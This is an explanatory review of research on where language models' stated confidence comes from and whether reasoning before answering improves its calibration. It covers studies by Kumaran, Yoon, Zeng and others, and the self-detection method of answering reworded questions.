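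## Where does the stated number come from inside the model?

After a chain of reasoning, Qwen3-32B's stated number was still informative, but the probability of its label was close to useless. The stated number therefore can't simply be that probability written as text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the number's source inside three open-weight models. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma 3 27B, the model they studied most.

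They asked whether the model works out its confidence when someone asks for it, or has already done so by the end of the answer and stored the result. They also asked whether the number is a readout of the answer's fluency, meaning how probable its tokens were, or comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. "Sydney" may have a high token probability because it often appears together with "Australia". If the model's stated confidence is only a readout of fluency, it would then be high too, and the model can't catch the error because the same signal produces both the mistake and the confidence. If the model instead evaluates the answer it has just written, it could still give low confidence.

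### The set-up

Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the researchers then gave it a new prompt containing the question, its earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The prompt ended in "Confidence:", and the model's next token indicated which phrase it chose. The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

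The two most important positions in this prompt are the answer newline, which is the line break right after the answer, and the confidence colon, which is the last token before the model writes its rating. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The instructions come after the answer newline, so the model must have computed any confidence stored at that newline before it reached the request.

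This argument has a small gap. Unlike an ordinary question, the prompt opens by announcing an answer that the model gave earlier, which may hint that an evaluation is coming.

### Five interventions

The researchers used steering to test whether a position holds a confidence signal that affects the rating. They took 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", all of them correct, and averaged the hidden states of each group at one position and layer. They then added the difference between the averages to the hidden state for a new question, or subtracted it. At the answer newline, this raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the confidence colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering a control token, the one right after the answer newline, had no effect on the rating.

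Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating:

1. Replace the answer's tokens at the input with averages from other questions. Gemma's confidence drops to the lowest class.
2. Save the hidden state at one position and layer from a normal run.
3. Put it back into the damaged run and see how much of the original confidence returns.

Restoring the answer newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the confidence colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that position.

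Noising does the reverse and tests whether a token position is necessary for the confidence rating. The researchers kept the answer unchanged and replaced one hidden state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. Replacing the state at the answer newline or the confidence colon partly disrupted the ratings, and the effect again appeared at earlier layers for the newline.

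The answer newline might hold information about the answer's content that only correlates with confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped the newline's hidden states between questions. Giving a low-confidence question the state from a high-confidence one raised its confidence rating, and the opposite swap lowered the rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence served as a baseline for the disruption caused by swapping itself. The effect peaked at layer 26.

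The last intervention blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier positions to compute a hidden state. The prompt was shorter and asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the confidence colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Blocking the colon's attention to the answer newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28.

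Together, the results suggest that information passes from the answer to the newline in the middle layers, and from there to the colon some layers later. *GrACE* (2026) trains the model to express its confidence at a position after the answer.

### What the partial effects leave open

The newline is clearly not the only route. Restoring it recovered only a quarter of the confidence, and blocking it left about four in five ratings unchanged. The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the newline and the colon. Blocking the direct link between them there had no effect, so the information can evidently travel through the tokens in between.

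In another test with that prompt, Kumaran and colleagues stopped every token after the answer from drawing on it, and 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline keep its access, 40% still changed. Some tokens in the instructions, which come after the request has begun, therefore probably draw on the answer directly. The researchers say their tests rule out the model computing its confidence on demand at the colon, but the tests are weaker evidence against it doing some of that computation elsewhere in the instructions.

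### Fluency or evaluation

To compare the stored signal with token probabilities, the researchers predicted Gemma's ratings from the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the answer's token log-probabilities, plus the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the answer newline explained another 38% at the best layer.

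The model chooses the answer's first token at the last position before the answer, so if the ratings were a readout of fluency, they should depend on that position. Steering, patching and noising there had no effect on the ratings, which is further evidence that they are not a readout of fluency.

This is good evidence against a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities, but weaker evidence of what the evaluation consists of. The six summaries cover only the answer that Gemma wrote, not how likely it was to give a different one. The newline's hidden state can also carry information about the question, such as how obscure it is. A separate evaluation is also not necessarily better, since the stated ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of the mean log-probability.

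### The other two models

Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern as Gemma, with weaker steering effects. Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, only partly matched this pattern. Patching and swapping again pointed to the answer newline, but noising that position had no effect, probably because the model had another copy of the confidence information. This information built up along the chain of reasoning, and by the end of the chain there was about as much of it as at the newline. Magistral also answered "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low-confidence cases to study.

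### Do models act on their confidence?

A stored evaluation matters more if it affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the choice between answering a question and declining to. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options each, and four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

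1. The models answered every question. The researchers recorded the token confidence, corrected by temperature scaling, and asked for a stated confidence in a separate prompt.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states towards high or low confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. The models had instructions to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

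In the second phase, GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and its token confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. The standardised effect of token confidence was 0.99, about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia.

Confidence was the best predictor, but GPT-4o used it rather poorly. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for its token confidence. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen the ones with the highest token confidence, its accuracy should have risen above 90%.

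Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence between declining and answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. That split is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the "decline" option, and the model declines when that option is the most probable one. The measure and the decision are therefore partly linked by definition.

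In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's earlier confidence affected whether it answered about as much as the threshold in its instructions did, with standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03. The model was far more cautious than its instructions required. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer.

Stated confidence also helped predict when each of the four models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token confidence. The two signals were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence seems to reflect something relevant to the model's decisions that token confidence does not capture. This part of the evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change stated confidence on its own.

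Just before the answer, Gemma's hidden state explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence. This seems to conflict with the TriviaQA experiments, where interventions at the equivalent position had no effect. The difference probably comes from the multiple-choice format, since the prompt already contains the possible answers and the model can evaluate them before it picks one. Consistent with this, the hidden state explained almost none of the variance at the end of the question, before the options.

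### When the answer makes little difference

If stated confidence comes from an evaluation of the answer, a different answer should usually get a different confidence. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) found that it often doesn't. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers, and compared how likely the model was to state each confidence level. The two distributions were nearly the same for most pairs of answers, with a long tail of exceptions. The result was much the same when one answer was right and the other wrong.

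Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still stated high confidence when meaningless padding tokens replaced the answer.

Telling the models to consider their answer barely helped, so the researchers trained them to do so. For each of 1,000 to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, they showed a model the right answer and one of its own wrong answers. The training rewarded the model for giving the right answer a clearly higher confidence than the wrong one, and for making the two average confidences add up to 1.

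| Model and test | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

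The gains carried over to MMLU, which was not in the training data. After training, padding out the answer also lowered the stated confidence, as it should. But on SciQ, where Gemma was right more than 90% of the time and already well calibrated, the training raised its ECE from 0.049 to 0.142.

Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. The training results are consistent with this but don't prove it. ConfTuner, which trains the stated number to match correctness without contrasting two answers to the same question, gave Gemma a higher AUROC on both tests in the table (0.83 and 0.76).

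### Whose answer it is

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They used MMLU to test GPT-5.2 and six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher each figure was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

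| Way of asking | Confidence, six models | ECE, six models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 |

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite gap. The gap also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, with average differences in confidence of 0.075 to 0.196.

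The researchers suggest an easy fix: present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. This lowers the stated confidence, but it may not make it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU the models rated all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any drop in confidence would have lowered the ECE. The researchers don't report AUROC. The wording also differed slightly between versions ("your answer" and "the answer"), so the answer's position may not explain the whole difference in confidence.

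Even when the answers were in the user's message, confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how it was asked for. When the answers were in the model's turn, it added up to between 198% and 315%.

### Do these findings conflict?

The model's preference for its own answers is compatible with a stored evaluation, because an evaluation can be biased. People also often become more confident in an option once they have chosen it. The TriviaQA experiments can't show where such a bias would enter, because Kumaran and colleagues always put the answer in the prompt and labelled it as the model's own.

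*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the position where the model is about to write the number. Adjusting those components cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. Some overconfidence may therefore enter when the model turns its evaluation into a number, though the researchers tested the components only at that position. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes Miao and Ungar's related finding that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie at right angles in the hidden states. In that case, a model can hold useful information about whether it is right without using it in the stated number.

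The findings on whether stated confidence depends on the answer are harder to reconcile. When researchers erased the answer, Gemma 3 27B's confidence fell to the lowest class, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stayed confident. One study used averaged tokens and only high-confidence cases, and the other used padding. The models also differed in how informative their confidence was to begin with. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71, and the models that Seo and colleagues trained started at 0.50 to 0.56. Model size alone doesn't explain this gap, because Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.65.

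The studies also compared different things. The steering and swapping experiments used hidden states from different questions, some with high confidence and some with low, so a signal that mostly tracked how hard the question is could pass both tests. Seo and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed only the answer. Zhao and colleagues did the same, and when they replaced a model's wrong answer with the true one, its leaning towards high confidence rose in some cases, fell in others and hardly changed in the rest.

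Most likely, the models do store an evaluation, but in many of them it depends more on the question than on the particular answer. Swapping the newline's hidden state between a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question would test this directly, but none of these studies did that.

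## Does reasoning before answering improve stated confidence?

In most of the experiments on where stated confidence comes from, the models answered straight away. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens first. When such a model states its confidence, it can use everything it wrote, including the alternatives it considered. But the probability of the answer's own tokens tends to become less informative, because the model has usually settled on the answer during its reasoning.

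### What happens to the answer's probability

In school mathematics, Ma and colleagues found that the final answer's probability was close to 1 even when the answer was wrong. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found a similar effect on MMLU. They tested seven models, including Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, once telling them to reply with only a letter and once telling them to think step by step first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference is probably a ceiling effect, since the right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise.

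Reasoning also changes which answers a model gives, so the researchers looked separately at questions where both prompts led to the same letter and accuracy was therefore identical. The ECE still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tests whether the probability still ranks right answers above wrong ones in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason, and a sister model trained to reason.

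| Questions | Answer probability: direct | Prompted | Trained | Agreement of ten samples: direct | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert exams) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

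With reasoning, the answer's probability got worse at ranking in every row. Agreement improved on three of the four tests but fell by half on pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either. A self-check similar to P(True) gave mixed results.

To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took chains of reasoning from OK-VQA that mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. So most of the loss on these questions occurred because the model had already written its answer in the reasoning.

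Models often settle on an answer long before they stop reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked confidence in the final answer at each step. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, this confidence was mostly near its starting or final level, so it tended to change suddenly rather than gradually. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. What a model writes after settling has little effect on the answer's probability, but it could still affect the confidence the model states.

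### Evidence that stated confidence improves

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. It used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (factual questions with one clear reading), and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model worked through the question, wrote an assessment of its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

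The researchers report that the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, but their full tables contain a fourth exception. The tables also give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.

The pattern remains without those figures. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, and a separate test that asked only for a phrase covered both modes. On TriviaQA, reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, while accuracy rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. Better accuracy also doesn't explain GLM-Z1's gains on NonambigQA, where it got fewer questions right than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

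Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning matter by removing them one at a time from the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 for the finer edits. They then gave each edited chain to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which stated its confidence.

| Reasoning the model saw | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
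|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.042 | 0.78 | 0.195 | 0.75 |
| No reasoning about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0.187 | 0.72 |
| No "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.262 | 0.78 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 | 0.69 | 0.359 | 0.62 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most, making the ECE about as bad as with no reasoning. This makes sense, because only a one-sided case for the answer remained. Reasoning explicitly about confidence made little difference. Without the hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident but ranked its answers better, mostly because it stated 65% for doubtful answers and 95% for the rest.

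The effect on AUROC is less clear than the researchers suggest. GPT-4.1 apparently edited chains that already lacked the reasoning about confidence, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Removing the alternatives hardly changed the AUROC on either dataset compared with that row.

Ordinary assistants also improved when their prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning the model writes, which it can produce with or without special training.

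### A second model reads the reasoning

If the confidence comes from the written reasoning, another model should be able to infer it from that reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with the same R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions from five datasets. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set budget, or by adding "Wait," whenever the model would have stopped early.

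They compared the stated number with semantic entropy. For this measure, the model answers the question ten times without reasoning, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and a split of seven to three gives 0.61. Higher values mean more doubt. Ten short answers use about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning, so the two methods can be compared at similar token counts.

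| Signal | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no reasoning | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Stated number, 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy but made stated confidence much better at identifying errors. Semantic entropy still had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, but in mathematics it was tested on answers written without reasoning. Three quarters of those answers were wrong, and their errors may be easier to detect.

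In the test with a second model, GPT-4o mini read the chain of reasoning, listed the candidate answers in it, and estimated how likely DeepSeek's model was to give each one. The entropy of those estimates served as the confidence score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the confidence that DeepSeek's model stated.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty, and that its stated confidence may only summarise the alternatives it wrote down. If so, the model has no information about its own reliability that an outside reader lacks.

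Their results support a weaker claim. The two scores were about equally reliable, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular questions and may rest partly on different evidence. GPT-4o mini could also have used its own knowledge of the subjects, but its score improved as it saw more reasoning, which suggests the text mattered.

The model still has some information about its reliability when it can't reason. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning, and Yoon and colleagues measured 0.69 for the same model on TriviaQA. Kumaran and colleagues found a stored confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, even though it had not reasoned first. A model with such a signal can still gain much more from reasoning, especially on problems it can't solve in one step.

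Anyone who can see the full reasoning may be able to get an equally good confidence score from a cheaper model. If a provider hides the reasoning, users can get whatever information it contains only through the stated confidence.

### Factual questions and "I don't know"

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable pattern. It compared ordinary assistants, models trained to imitate long chains of reasoning, and models that were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The tests included AIME (competition mathematics) and SimpleQA and FreshQA (factual questions). The last column shows how many of the factual questions each model declined to answer.

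| Model | Training | AIME: ECE | SimpleQA: ECE | FreshQA: ECE | FreshQA: AUROC | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Assistant | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.438 | 0.73 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 0.240 | 0.702 | 0.483 | 0.77 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.183 | 0.624 | 0.442 | 0.79 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assistant | 0.570 | 0.515 | 0.356 | 0.74 | 480 |
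| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 0.136 | 0.324 | 0.299 | 0.77 | 81 |

Calibration improved greatly in mathematics, but much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B got 10% of the AIME problems right and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 66%. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 0.85 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, so confidence was already high and rose much less than accuracy. Confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.81, and to 0.93 for Skywork.

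On factual questions, imitation training made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning brought it back to about where it started. Smaller models, with 14 billion parameters, were still less well calibrated than the assistant after both kinds of training. Only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved.

The reasoning models also almost never declined to answer, whereas the assistants could skip questions they didn't know. This affects the ECE because it covers only attempted questions. On questions that both kinds of 32-billion-parameter model attempted, imitation training still raised the ECE, but only from 0.591 to 0.640. On questions that only R1-Distill-Qwen-32B attempted, it was right less than 4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717.

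### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork's model, so the choice of models can't explain why their results differ. The choice of questions probably explains part of it. The 32-billion-parameter models answered 5% to 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with more than 70% of TriviaQA questions. Reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never learned, but it does let a model check its steps in mathematics.

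The effect of reasoning also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues mainly used labelled levels. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead, three of the four reasoning models they tested had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts, though only GLM-Z1's was clearly higher. All four still had a better AUROC, by 0.07 to 0.15.

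This matches the FreshQA results, where imitation training raised both the ECE and the AUROC. Reasoning seems to improve the ranking of answers more reliably than it improves calibration. But it doesn't always improve the ranking. The AUROC stayed near 0.61 on SimpleQA for all three 32-billion-parameter models, and Merdjanovska and colleagues found no gain for Qwen3-32B on classification tasks.

Training is another likely factor. The distilled models that Zeng and colleagues tested were built on base models, so they may never have learned to decline to answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers as systematically overconfident, but in this comparison reinforcement learning lowered ECE after imitation training.

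### Whether longer reasoning helps

Models tend to state lower confidence after longer chains of reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found this on science questions, and *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found it on tasks with several solutions. Hard questions lead to both long chains and low confidence, so these results don't show that longer reasoning itself lowers confidence. Experiments that force a model to reason for longer are more informative.

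Podolak and Verma saw large gains from forcing their model to reason, but it started from no reasoning at all. When Yoon and colleagues made models keep reasoning after they had finished, calibration did not reliably improve. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that larger reasoning budgets made calibration worse. Their models judged how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and became more overconfident with larger budgets. Reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy on this task, and a model that could search for evidence reached 89.3%.

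Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) report a more positive result in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, where a larger reasoning budget increased both the number of correct answers and the model's confidence in them. So extra reasoning probably helps while the model is still finding alternatives or catching mistakes. If the model lacks the relevant facts, further reasoning may only add support for an answer it has already chosen.

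*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model commits to an early guess and that everything it writes afterwards builds on that guess. The paper's own small test gives this idea little support. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with the shortest reasoning budget to 0.015 with the longest.

### Training on confidence changes the reasoning

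The influence can also run the other way. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small models to state their confidence and found that the models began to check their work. The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten chains of reasoning for each GSM8K training question, and compute the share that reach the right answer.
2. Use that share, as a percentage, as the confidence label for the question.
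3. Train the model to write the label after its answer. The training loss covers only the confidence tokens, so the model gets no examples of checking and no direct reward for accuracy.

After training, Llama 3.2 3B's AUROC on GSM8K test questions rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, found self-checking in 20% of the model's replies, up from under 1.5% before training. The model would write a phrase such as "let me double-check" and then recalculate, mostly when its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500, a harder test that was not in the training data.

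The training could affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence. In a control with random labels, the model's replies were 49 tokens shorter than with the real labels, which removed most of the 62-token increase, and accuracy was 2.1 points lower. This suggests that the content of the labels matters. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved less. On MATH-500, its AUROC stayed at 0.60 and its accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

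Jang and colleagues also had the Llama model retry low-confidence questions with a different prompt. Among the 159 questions in the two lowest confidence groups, accuracy rose by about 55 percentage points. Most first answers in those groups were presumably wrong, so any second attempt would have corrected some of them. A second attempt with the original prompt would show how much of the gain came from the new prompt.

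No one seems to have directly replicated the self-checking result on newer models. Related work from 2026 has mixed results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B on labels based on self-consistency. It reports a negative result for its pre-registered plan and a fix devised afterwards. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* trained the confidence that a model states after it finishes reasoning. The model then stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not fall.

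The trained Llama model was about as well calibrated when it stated its confidence before reasoning as after. This suggests that a trained model doesn't need to write out the alternatives before it can state a useful number. But the two numbers may measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right. Jang and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same label, so their training taught the model to estimate whether it can solve the question.

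## Can a model find its errors by answering reworded questions?

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer however the question is worded. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) based a method called self-detection on this idea in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*. They had seen ChatGPT give two different wrong names for the lyricist of an Indian patriotic song, one when asked who had "written the lyrics" and the other when asked who "the lyricist" was. In self-detection, the model rewords a question and answers every version, and disagreement among the answers is treated as a sign that it hasn't learned the fact. The method needs no further training and no outside source.

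The paper uses "verbalisation" to mean the wording of a question, not verbalised confidence, and the model never states how confident it is.

### Rewording, answering and grouping

The first part of the method has five steps:

1. Reword the question ten times. For open questions, the model writes the new versions itself and then checks that each still asks the same thing. For multiple-choice questions, the software changes the order of the options, and for arithmetic problems it changes the names of the people.
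2. Have the model answer each version with greedy decoding, so that differences come from the wording and not from random sampling.
3. Compare the answers. Software can match letters and numbers exactly. For free text, the model judges whether two answers are the same or contradict each other.
4. Group the answers. Each new answer joins the first group whose randomly chosen member it matches, or starts a group of its own.
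5. Compute the entropy of the groups.

This is the calculation behind semantic entropy, applied to answers to different wordings instead of repeated answers to one. With $N_l$ of the $n$ answers in group $l$, it is

$$H = -\sum_l \frac{N_l}{n}\log\frac{N_l}{n}$$

The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, so greater disagreement would give a lower score. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 with natural logarithms, and the entropy is about 0.90 nats. If all ten answers were different, the entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30.

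The entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it doesn't show which group contains the answer to the original question. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second score, the share of the other answers that match the original one. In the example, this share is 5/9 if the original answer is in the largest group and 0 if it matches no other answer.

Some of the disagreement comes from the method itself. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 93% to 95% of the reworded open questions had kept their meaning, and the grouping had a precision of 81% to 90% on these questions.

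### How unusual the question is

The second part ignores the answers and measures how unexpected the question's wording is to the model. For a question $q$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the negative log-likelihood is

$$A(q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative natural logs add up to 0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91 = 6.91. Rare names and odd phrasing raise this total, but length does too, so the method also uses the average per token (2.30 here). The total averaged 228 for the questions that Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, got wrong and 204 for those it got right. Longer questions may explain part of that gap.

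This part needs the probabilities of the question's tokens, which the researchers couldn't get for ChatGPT or GPT-4. They therefore ran only the first part on those two models, and both parts on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B.

The researchers combined the parts with XGBoost, which fits a series of decision trees. They trained it on questions with known answers to predict whether the language model was wrong, using four numbers: the entropy, the share of matching answers, and the two versions of the negative log-likelihood. Each dataset supplied 500 such questions for training and 500 for choosing settings. The four numbers can also be combined without labelled data, by scaling them to the same range and adding them up, but this lowered the PR-AUC by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

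### The results from 2023

The tests covered commonsense reasoning (ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA), arithmetic (GSM8K and SVAMP) and factual questions (FaVIQ and ComQA). The baselines included self-consistency over ten samples and SelfCheckGPT, which also compares a reply with further samples. The table gives PR-AUC in percent.

| Test | ChatGPT: chance | Best rival | Self-detection | Llama 2: chance | Best rival | Self-detection |
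|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10.78 | 23.60 | 40.86 | 64.27 | 71.17 | 77.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.49 | 39.38 | 40.23 | 58.93 | 62.92 | 71.95 |
| GSM8K | 11.77 | 52.71 | 56.29 | 34.25 | 47.43 | 50.38 |
| SVAMP | 17.94 | 30.50 | 28.18 | 57.43 | 63.84 | 70.33 |
| FaVIQ | 45.96 | 57.09 | 59.65 | 31.44 | 59.16 | 39.83 |
| ComQA | 27.05 | 39.56 | 42.86 | 37.27 | 65.34 | 52.36 |

Self-detection scored higher than every other method in 20 of the 24 pairings of model and test, when GPT-4 and Vicuna are included in the count. It trailed by the most on FaVIQ with Llama 2, where plain self-consistency scored 59.16.

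These figures are less reliable than they appear. Each test had about 200 questions, and ChatGPT got only about a tenth of the ARC questions wrong, so its score there depends on about 20 errors. Training the method also required labelled questions, which rivals such as self-consistency did not use. The task was to detect wrong answers, so the chance levels should match each model's share of wrong answers. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, they mostly match the share of right answers instead, so the two classes may have been swapped.

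A fairer test of rewording compares it with asking the original question repeatedly, while keeping the second part of the method the same. Zhao and colleagues also ran this comparison, and rewording did better on all six tests for Vicuna but on only two of the six for Llama 2.

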